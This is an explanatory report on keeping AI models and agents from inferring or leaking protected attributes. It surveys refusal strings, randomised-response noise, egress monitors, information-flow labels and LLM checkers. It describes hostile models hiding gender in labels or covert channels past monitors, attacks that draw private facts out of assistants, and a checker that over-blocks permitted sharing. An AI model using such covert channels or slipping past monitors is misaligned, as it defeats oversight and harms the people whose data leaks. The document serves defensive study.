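On one set of invented posts, Llama 3.1 inferred the writer's attributes correctly 57% of the time without the string and never with it. The accuracy of three other open models fell from around 50% to between 2% and 6%. Qwen2.5 often began with a refusal and then answered anyway, so Yan and colleagues searched for strings that made it answer wrongly instead of refusing. The search needs the model's token probabilities, and they didn't apply it to closed models such as GPT-4o.

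They also built a tool that anonymises posts by rewriting the most revealing passages. Its success varied greatly with the attribute:

| Attribute | Correct guesses, original post | Anonymised post | Post with the added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| Location | 74% | 7% | 0% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% | 0% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% | 0% |
| Income | 51% | 41% | 4% |

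Yan and colleagues point out that gender and income have few possible values, so an attacker can still get a usable answer out of an anonymised post. For gender, much of this is chance, since a model with no clues will still be right about half the time, whereas it would hardly ever name the right birthplace. An accuracy of 53% on gender may therefore mean that the anonymiser removed nearly all the evidence. Having few values doesn't fully explain such small drops, since accuracy on education also barely changed, from 16% to 15%.

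The zeros in the last column are equally misleading, because they count a refusal as a failed guess. When Yan and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess at random after a refusal, the success rate across all attributes rose to between 13% and 18%. For gender alone, random guessing would bring it back to 50%. Worse, anyone who deletes the added string recovers the original post with all its clues, so the string makes automated profiling harder only for people who don't notice it.

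### A refusal is not a limit on information

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, put the difference between refusing and limiting information into formal terms. They were concerned with dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, but the definitions fit forbidden attributes too. They distinguish two adversaries:

- A *security adversary* wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output. The attack succeeds if the output is on the forbidden list and fails otherwise.
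- An *inferential adversary* wants to know something and doesn't care how the model puts it. Success is measured by how much more confident the adversary becomes in a forbidden conclusion.

Refusal tests measure protection against the security adversary. A smile detector would get a perfect score if it answered every question about smiling and refused every question about gender. But the advertising firm, an inferential adversary, would still guess gender from the answers about smiling.

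To protect against the inferential adversary, Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage from an exchange h as

Σ p(a | h) log [p(a | h) / p(a)],

where the sum covers only the forbidden answers a, p(a) is the adversary's belief in an answer beforehand, and p(a | h) is the belief afterwards. A system provides *information censorship* at level ε for k questions if the expected leakage stays below ε whichever k questions the adversary asks and whatever the adversary believed at the start, within some agreed range of beliefs. Ordinary mutual information would add up the changes for every answer. The restriction to forbidden ones makes sense for weapons, where nobody minds if a user becomes confident in a harmless mistake. With gender, both "woman" and "man" are forbidden, so the two measures coincide, and the truthful smile answer leaks 0.029 bits per shopper.

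One mechanism that meets the definition is a form of randomised response. With probability t the system returns the model's answer, and otherwise it returns something uninformative, such as a blank. The right value is

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from one answer),

or 1 if that is smaller. Suppose the shop allows 0.01 bits per shopper and the firm starts with even odds. Then t is about 0.34, and the service answers roughly one request in three. Legitimate users lose in the same proportion, because the blanks are useless to them as well. To stay within 0.01 bits over ten visits, the service could answer only about one request in thirty, because the leakage adds up.

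Glukhov and colleagues prove that every mechanism that meets the definition has some trade-off of this kind. There is an upper limit on how much a legitimate user can learn from an answer, and it depends on ε and on how far the user's question differs from the forbidden one. If the two are nearly the same, the user can learn little more than the adversary is allowed to. A shop's question about smiles is fairly remote from gender, but a doctor's assistant that must discuss insulin without revealing diabetes is dealing with two closely related questions.

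The definition also requires an engineer to know the largest possible leakage, over every question and every starting belief, before setting t. This is easy to calculate for a detector with two answers, but no one knows how to do it for a language model that writes letters. Refusal training is popular partly because a developer can at least count refusals.

### The case for training, and how far it generalises

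Training is still worth using alongside code outside the model, even though trained restrictions often fail, because it can do two things that rounding, padding and fixed delays can't.

Removal is the only one of these tools that acts on inference itself. Code that sees only a system's outputs cannot enforce a rule that forbids the system to work out an attribute, even privately. Removal also helps an honest provider whose network has overlearned, because it only has to reduce an accidental leak, not defeat a sender who is hiding a code. Training against an opponent may remove some of the information about the unwanted attribute, as it did with race in Elazar and Goldberg's Twitter experiments.

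Training can also affect what a model conveys in free text. A filter could delete the word "diabetic" from the hotel letters in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but asking for a refrigerator without giving the reason requires understanding the letter. Their privacy instruction achieved some of this, and training might make a model do it without being instructed.

How well this training works depends on how far it carries over to situations unlike the training examples. A model that has learned to refuse "Is this speaker a woman?" may still write "Dear Sarah" more often than "Dear James" when the speaker is a woman. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models and tested how they behaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test, but not on separate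 audits. Training a model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better, and reduced the model's misbehaviour on the test to almost nothing. Training on documents that explain the principles Claude should follow also helped.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in December 2026. His *Interpretability team priorities update* concludes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

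Neither source deals with forbidden attributes, so applying them here takes some guesswork. They suggest that a provider who trains a model on a list of banned questions will mostly teach it to refuse those questions. Teaching it why a person might want to keep a diagnosis private seems more likely to affect the hotel letter. To find out, the provider would have to test the model on kinds of message absent from its training, and count how often a reader could guess the diagnosis rather than how often the model refused to name it.

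## Restricting inputs, outputs and message rates by design

Code outside a model can limit what the model receives, what it sends and how often it sends it. These limits hold regardless of how well the model's training generalises. But only limits on inputs can stop the model from inferring an attribute. Limits on outputs and message rates restrict how much of the inference an observer receives.

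### Withholding the input

If G is gender, X is everything the model receives about a shopper, and Z is anything it computes from X, then

I(G;Z) ≤ I(G;X).

Processing can lose information about gender but can't create any. If the input X is independent of gender, so is every internal number, score, sentence and delay that the model produces from it. This guarantee is the broadest in this section. It holds even if the provider hides codes in the output or an observer collects thousands of answers.

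The condition is hard to meet, though. Suppose the shop crops each photograph to the mouth before the smile detector receives it. Hair and eye makeup disappear, but lipstick and stubble may remain. The shop could instead send only the positions of a few points on the lips, like the landmarks that Azure Face returns. That would remove the lipstick and stubble, but would probably make the detector less accurate on faint smiles. The shape of the mouth may still be a clue to gender, and the smile itself is one, because women smile more in the invented shop. If the input were fully independent of gender, no detector in that shop could be more than 90% accurate about smiles.

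Reducing the input is worthwhile even if the reduced input still contains some information about gender. The detector can't reveal more about gender than the lip positions do, and engineers can test a dozen numbers for clues to gender far more thoroughly than a million pixels.

Removing only the named fields is a much weaker measure. Facebook's modified audience tool stopped using gender but still used online behaviour correlated with it. With X-rays, withholding race may require withholding the image itself, since networks could predict race better than chance from images of 4 × 4 pixels.

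Withholding sensitive data has the least downside when the task doesn't need it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents that store results from one request and reuse them in the next. For each request, a language model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. This planner receives short descriptions of the stored results but never their contents. It can plan to send a stored invoice to an accountant without reading the invoice, so it can't infer anything from what the invoice says. A description such as "insulin prescription" would itself be a clue, however. A second model may read the contents while the plan is running, but it can't change the plan. The drawback is that the planner can't revise its plan after an unexpected result.

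### Showing only pass or fail

When a model does need the sensitive data, its operator can use code outside the model to limit the output to a fixed list of answers. The shop's rounding code does this for the smile detector. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture for an operating system that would apply the idea to everything an agent sends. A gateway would accept only structured messages, check every field, control the rate of messages and pad them to disguise their size.

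Nuclear weapons inspectors have developed an extreme form of output restriction. Under a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, an inspector would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead, while the host country would want to keep its design secret. Radiation measurements can confirm that a warhead is real, but they reveal too much about its design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the usual solution, an "information barrier" of electronics or software that handles the classified measurements and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail" for each property. Even the list of properties may be sensitive, because it has to describe real warheads.

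One bit is far too little to describe a warhead's design, but it is enough to reveal gender. The more useful lesson for forbidden attributes is that once the raw data is hidden, both sides have to trust the device that processes it.

Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, distinguish between authentication, which convinces the inspector that nobody has tampered with such a device, and certification, which convinces the host that it is safe to use and doesn't store or transmit secrets. The two conflict because a host who takes the device apart to certify it has a good opportunity to tamper with it. Under New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send copies 30 days ahead. The host could also spend eight hours examining and partly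 dismantling the equipment with the inspector present.

Vavrek and colleagues showed that a small software change can hide missing material from an inspection. They left a detector's analysis program alone and replaced functions in numpy, a common software library that the program used. In one attack, the replacement duplicated a random 10% of the gamma-ray detections during the hours of the inspection, so a host could remove about a tenth of a weapon's radioactive material without the loss showing. Checking the program's own source code would not have revealed the tampering. Their proposed test runs the device through the same secret sequence of random settings before and after the host has had it, and compares the results. The test detected both kinds of tampering they tried, but they still consider authentication an open problem.

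Both checks are harder on a digital barrier because its chips may contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues therefore built a barrier from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, with no software or programmable chips (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026). Inspectors can X-ray each part or dismantle samples.

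Their device also withholds data at the input. It sends neutrons through the object and uses their arrival times to distinguish their energies. It grounds any detector signal that falls outside two agreed time windows before anything can record it. The circuit counts the remaining neutrons and shows the total on a row of lights. Only 15 of the 500 parts carry the full signal.

A count gives more information than a pass or fail and could reveal something about the warhead, so the host puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The inspector can compare the object's counts with those of a warhead already accepted as genuine, but can't work out what either contains. In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

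Both sides still have to take a lot on trust. Someone could substitute a doctored part at the factory or during shipping. Kowitt and colleagues made the circuit easy to inspect, but the detector, its power supply, the cables and the connection to the neutron source are all outside it. They also leave the certification procedure to future work. The reference warhead has to be genuine too.

The smile detector's manager is in an easier position because she wrote the rounding code and can read it. But the rounding removes detail, so the advertising firm can no longer tell a grin from a faint smile or choose its own threshold, just as an inspector who sees "fail" doesn't learn why.

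### Adding noise where the model can't remove it

A single yes-or-no answer can still reveal gender if the model is hostile. Noise can prevent certainty, but only if code outside the model adds it. Tiwari, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination*, describe a system built on this principle, the Sealed Inference Frame. The four work at Google, TikTok, Snowflake and LinkedIn, but developed it independently of their employers. It is for advertisers who want to know a website visitor's seniority, job function, employer size and industry. The model runs in the visitor's own browser, and the system has three parts:

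- A sealed worker runs the model. The browser denies it all network access, and it can only return one value for each of the four categories.
- A bridge checks each value against a list of permitted ones, adds noise and passes it on.
- A collector in the web page attaches the noisy labels to the request that goes to advertisers.

The vendor can replace the model every week without anyone having to trust it, because the model can't reach the network or bypass the noise. Everyone has to trust the browser, and the website's owner also has to trust the bridge and the collector, which together are a few hundred lines of code and rarely change.

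The noise is a version of randomised response. In a category with C values, the bridge keeps the model's value with probability p and otherwise picks one of the others, each with probability q:

p = e^ε / (e^ε + C − 1),

q = (1 − p) / (C − 1).

The parameter ε sets how much a label can reveal. Since p/q = e^ε, setting ε to 3 makes any label at most about 20 times as likely under one true value as under another. Seniority has five values, so

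p = 20.09 / 24.09 ≈ 0.834,

q = 0.166 / 4 ≈ 0.0415.

A hostile model that could choose freely among five values would send log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The noise uses up part of that, namely the entropy of the bridge's random choice:

−0.834 log₂ 0.834 − 4 × 0.0415 log₂ 0.0415 ≈ 0.98 bits.

The capacity is the difference, 1.34 bits. The same calculation gives 1.24 bits for employer size, 1.45 for job function and 1.26 for industry. The bridge sends each category at most once a week, so even a malicious model can leak at most about 5.3 bits per site per week.

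This is a useful limit on tracking. A browser's technical details can amount to an 18-bit fingerprint, which would take more than three weeks to leak through the labels on one site. But it hardly protects a binary attribute. Suppose half the visitors are women, and a hostile model that has correctly inferred each visitor's gender reports "manager" for women and "director" for men. An observer who sees one of these labels guesses accordingly, and tosses a coin if the noise has produced one of the other three. The observer is right with probability

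0.834 + ½ × 3 × 0.0415 ≈ 0.90.

So an observer can guess gender correctly about 90% of the time from just one seniority label. If the model encoded gender in all four labels and the observer went with the majority, the guess would be correct about 98% of the time.

More noise would leak less about gender but would also make the permitted answer less accurate. Suppose the shop wants to limit the firm to 60% accuracy on gender with any detector, in a population with equal numbers of women and men. The shop's code would have to flip the smile label 40% of the time. Even a perfect smile detector's answers would then be right only 60% of the time, because the code flips the label just as often when it encodes smiling as when it encodes gender.

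Noise affects statistics much less than answers about individuals. Since the shop knows how often its code flips a label, it can correct for this when it estimates the share of smiling shoppers. With 40% of the labels flipped, it would need about 25 times as many shoppers for the same precision. Tiwari and colleagues use much less noise. For seniority, their setting increases the variance of an estimate by a factor of only 1.6, though 17% of individual labels are wrong. For industry, which has 20 values, almost half of the individual labels are wrong.

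They acknowledge that this is weak protection by the usual formal standard. The four values of ε add up to about 12, so a given full set of labels could be about 160,000 times as likely for one person as for another. They rely more on the system's structure, including a rule that withholds labels in small companies, where a label might single someone out.

The details of that rule matter because a missing label can be a clue. If the bridge withheld labels only from people with rare jobs, a blank would mean "rare job". Random replacements can also make someone unique by giving them a label that nobody else in the company has. In a simulation, 3.7% of employees were unique within their company before the system sent any label, and 16.3% were unique if it sent seniority and job function without noise. Withholding labels person by person and then adding noise left 4.5% unique. When the rule depended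 only on the type of company, and the bridge drew replacements only from values common there, 3.7% were unique, the same as before any label was sent.

### Limiting the number of answers

An observer who receives many independently noisy answers about the same person can average the noise away. The Sealed Inference Frame prevents this by having the bridge send the same noisy label for a visitor on a given site as long as the model reports the same value for that visitor there. Repeated page views then reveal no more than a single view.

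This works against an observer who averages an honest model's labels. A hostile model can get fresh noise by changing the labels it uses as a code, for example from "manager" and "director" one week to two others the next. Then only the limit of one label per week slows the leak. Each site also adds its own noise, so sites that recognise the same visitor can pool their labels to average out the noise.

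A query budget has to count failures as well as answers, because failures can leak information too. In CaMeL, a defence for AI agents, each untracked retry can leak a bit of information. Girrens and Wang avoid this problem by giving the planner one attempt per request and not telling it why a plan failed, but then a single fixable mistake ends the request.

For a forbidden attribute, the budget also has to apply to each person the data describes. A limit on each customer of the smile service wouldn't be enough, because ten customers who each ask about the same shopper could combine their answers. But to count answers per shopper, the shop would have to recognise people when they return, which is more intrusive than detecting their smiles. The Sealed Inference Frame avoids this by using the identifier the website already assigns to each visitor. If the visitor has declined an identifier, the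 frame sends nothing.

Budgets help most when each answer is only a weak clue. With an honest detector in the invented shop, a budget of one answer per shopper limits the firm to 60% accuracy in guessing gender, compared with about 75% from eleven independent answers. But with only one answer, the shop can't tell whether a shopper who came in frowning left smiling. If the detector is hostile and no noise is added, even a budget of one answer is too high.

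### Cleaning up text and images

If a system has to write sentences or send pictures, its operators can't limit its outputs to a short list, but they can rewrite each one in a standard form, which removes the sender's free choices. If the shop's code always reported a smile in the same words, it would replace the detector's 16 equivalent sentences with one and remove the four hidden bits.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that limits hidden data in everything an AI agent sends. It first removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and puts data fields in a fixed order, none of which changes what a reader sees. Later stages standardise spacing and punctuation, replace synonyms with a single preferred word, and turn active and passive sentences into one form. The monitor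 also estimates how many bits of hidden data each message could contain and subtracts them from a budget for its destination, which refills over time. Once the budget runs out, the monitor can delay or block suspicious messages.

To test it, Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in messages and others that try to recover them after the monitor has done its work. The results for text were:

| Hiding place | Capacity removed by default | Capacity removed with every stage active |
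|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters, order of data fields | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing, punctuation, synonyms, blocks of encoded data | 0% | 100% |
| Average over all the text tests | 60.2% | 100% |

By default, the later stages only record what they find. They detected the hidden data in the second row every time but let it through, because enforcing these stages might damage legitimate messages, such as a long piece of code or a carefully laid out table. Full protection therefore means losing some formatting and wording. It also adds delay if the monitor sends messages at a constant rate.

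The 100% means that Metere's own programs recovered nothing, but a sender might hide data somewhere those programs don't check. An optional stage has a language model rephrase the whole message, which should destroy many more codes. Metere left this stage out of the measurements because its output varies. If the model is unavailable, the stage lets the message through unchanged.

For images, the monitor reduces each colour value from 256 levels to 64. This changes no value by more than two levels, which people can't see, and it destroys data hidden in the last two binary digits. Metere's decoders recovered 50.6% and 50.0% of the bits from those digits, no better than guessing. But a sender who knows this can use the next digit up, as Metere acknowledges. That digit can carry three million bits in a colour picture with a million pixels. Removing that digit too would make the changes borderline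 visible.

The monitor could limit but not close one of the channels that Metere tested, the average brightness of an image. Giving every image the same brightness would ruin the pictures, so the monitor rounds the average to one of eight levels, which leaves up to three bits per image. Even two levels would leave one bit, which is enough for a single chart to reveal a person's gender if an agent makes charts about women brighter than charts about men. Metere also points out that no monitor can remove the bit that an agent conveys by choosing whether to send a message.

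Metere has a commercial interest in these results because the monitor is part of Enclawed, the product of Metere's company. Another paper, *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), presents a related framework for regulated industries such as finance and healthcare.

Cleaning up a message is meant to preserve its meaning, which is the deeper problem for forbidden attributes because the meaning itself can reveal them. A request for a halal meal suggests the guest's religion just as strongly in standardised English. The method suits the smile detector, whose messages are allowed to convey only one fact. Even there, having the shop's own code turn the label into a fixed sentence would be simpler and safer.

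### Labels that follow the data

An agent that reads someone's email and writes to other people needs a rule about what its messages can say, or at least about where the information in them can come from. Information-flow control gives every piece of data a label, such as "public" or "secret", and anything the agent computes from several pieces takes the strictest label among them. Code outside the model checks the label before a message is sent.

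Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which conversations with a language model also carry labels. When a program adds a secret to a conversation, the whole conversation becomes secret, and so does every later reply in it. Any word the model writes may depend on anything it has read, and a guarantee that holds for every model has to assume that it does. If a model has read a diabetes diagnosis and then writes "We look forward to our stay", the sentence probably has nothing to do with diabetes, but nobody can verify that from the sentence.

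In return, they get a proof that changing a program's secret inputs can't change the probabilities of its public outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. This property, a form of noninterference, holds for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof requires no assumptions about how the model behaves, and the proof-checking language Lean has verified it. The same verified code also runs the agents.

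The exception matters for small secrets. Suppose a program adds the sentence "The guest needs a refrigerator" to a public conversation only if a secret record mentions diabetes. If the record does mention it, the interpreter stops the program before it adds the sentence, because that would reveal the secret. Otherwise, the program continues and sends its message. An observer who knows the program can therefore infer the diagnosis from whether a message arrives. Garby and colleagues accept this leak of up to one bit per run, as most such systems do. One bit reveals very little about a bank balance, but it is enough to reveal whether somebody has diabetes.

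A designer can avoid the leak by making the public part of the program independent of the record. For example, the assistant could ask every hotel about a refrigerator, whoever the guest is. The question would then reveal nothing about whether the guest has diabetes, and guests who don't need a refrigerator would lose very little.

Labels can make agents much less useful. Label checks reduced the share of tasks that Girrens and Wang's agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on a standard set, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version with linked requests. Most of the loss came from a second kind of label, which stops untrusted data from influencing important actions, so secrecy labels alone would probably reduce completion less. A careful design can also avoid some of the loss. With its labels enforced, Garby and colleagues' agent completed 36 of 48 attempts at banking tasks. CaMeL, using the same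 language model, completed 32 without its security policies and 18 with them.

### Letting a model judge what is safe

Strict labels would stop an assistant that has read one private record from sending anything to an outsider, even a reply about the weather. Practical systems therefore need a way to release harmless messages. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a defence for personal assistants that uses a second language model for this. Ordinary code tracks which private records the assistant has read and intercepts everything it tries to send. If the recipient isn't on a trusted list, the code gives the second model the records and the proposed message, and the model outputs "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

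Shim and colleagues prove that content derived from a private record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if this checker wrongly answers "SAFE". The code guarantees that the check runs, but whether the answer is right depends on what a language model has learned.

This arrangement still protects private information much better than relying on the assistant to follow privacy rules. In one attack, an outsider gives the assistant a list of true and false statements about someone's health and asks it to delete the false ones. The assistant never writes anything private, but the outsider can infer that the remaining statements are true. This attack revealed 75.6% of the private items when the assistant had only written privacy rules, and 2.3% with FlowSeal. The checker has an advantage here because it never sees the attacker's conversation. Across all the attacks tested, FlowSeal leaked between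 0% and 3.3% of the items.

To find out how much the checker contributes, they replaced it with a fixed answer and tested an attack that disguises a request for private facts as work on a shared document:

| Checker's answer | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's judgement | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always "SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

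The zero is partly due to the test's design, in which no recipient was on the trusted list and the records' owners never answered requests for permission. FlowSeal's safety and usefulness still depend almost entirely on the checker's judgement. The checker's main weakness is that it can miss a private fact the assistant has reworded. Shim and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless, but they didn't test this attack.

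FlowSeal can also be too cautious when sharing is allowed. In another test, the owners agreed to release their records whenever the assistant asked. Assistants with only written privacy rules shared 61–67% of the requested items, while the one with FlowSeal shared 33%, mainly because it asked for permission less often.
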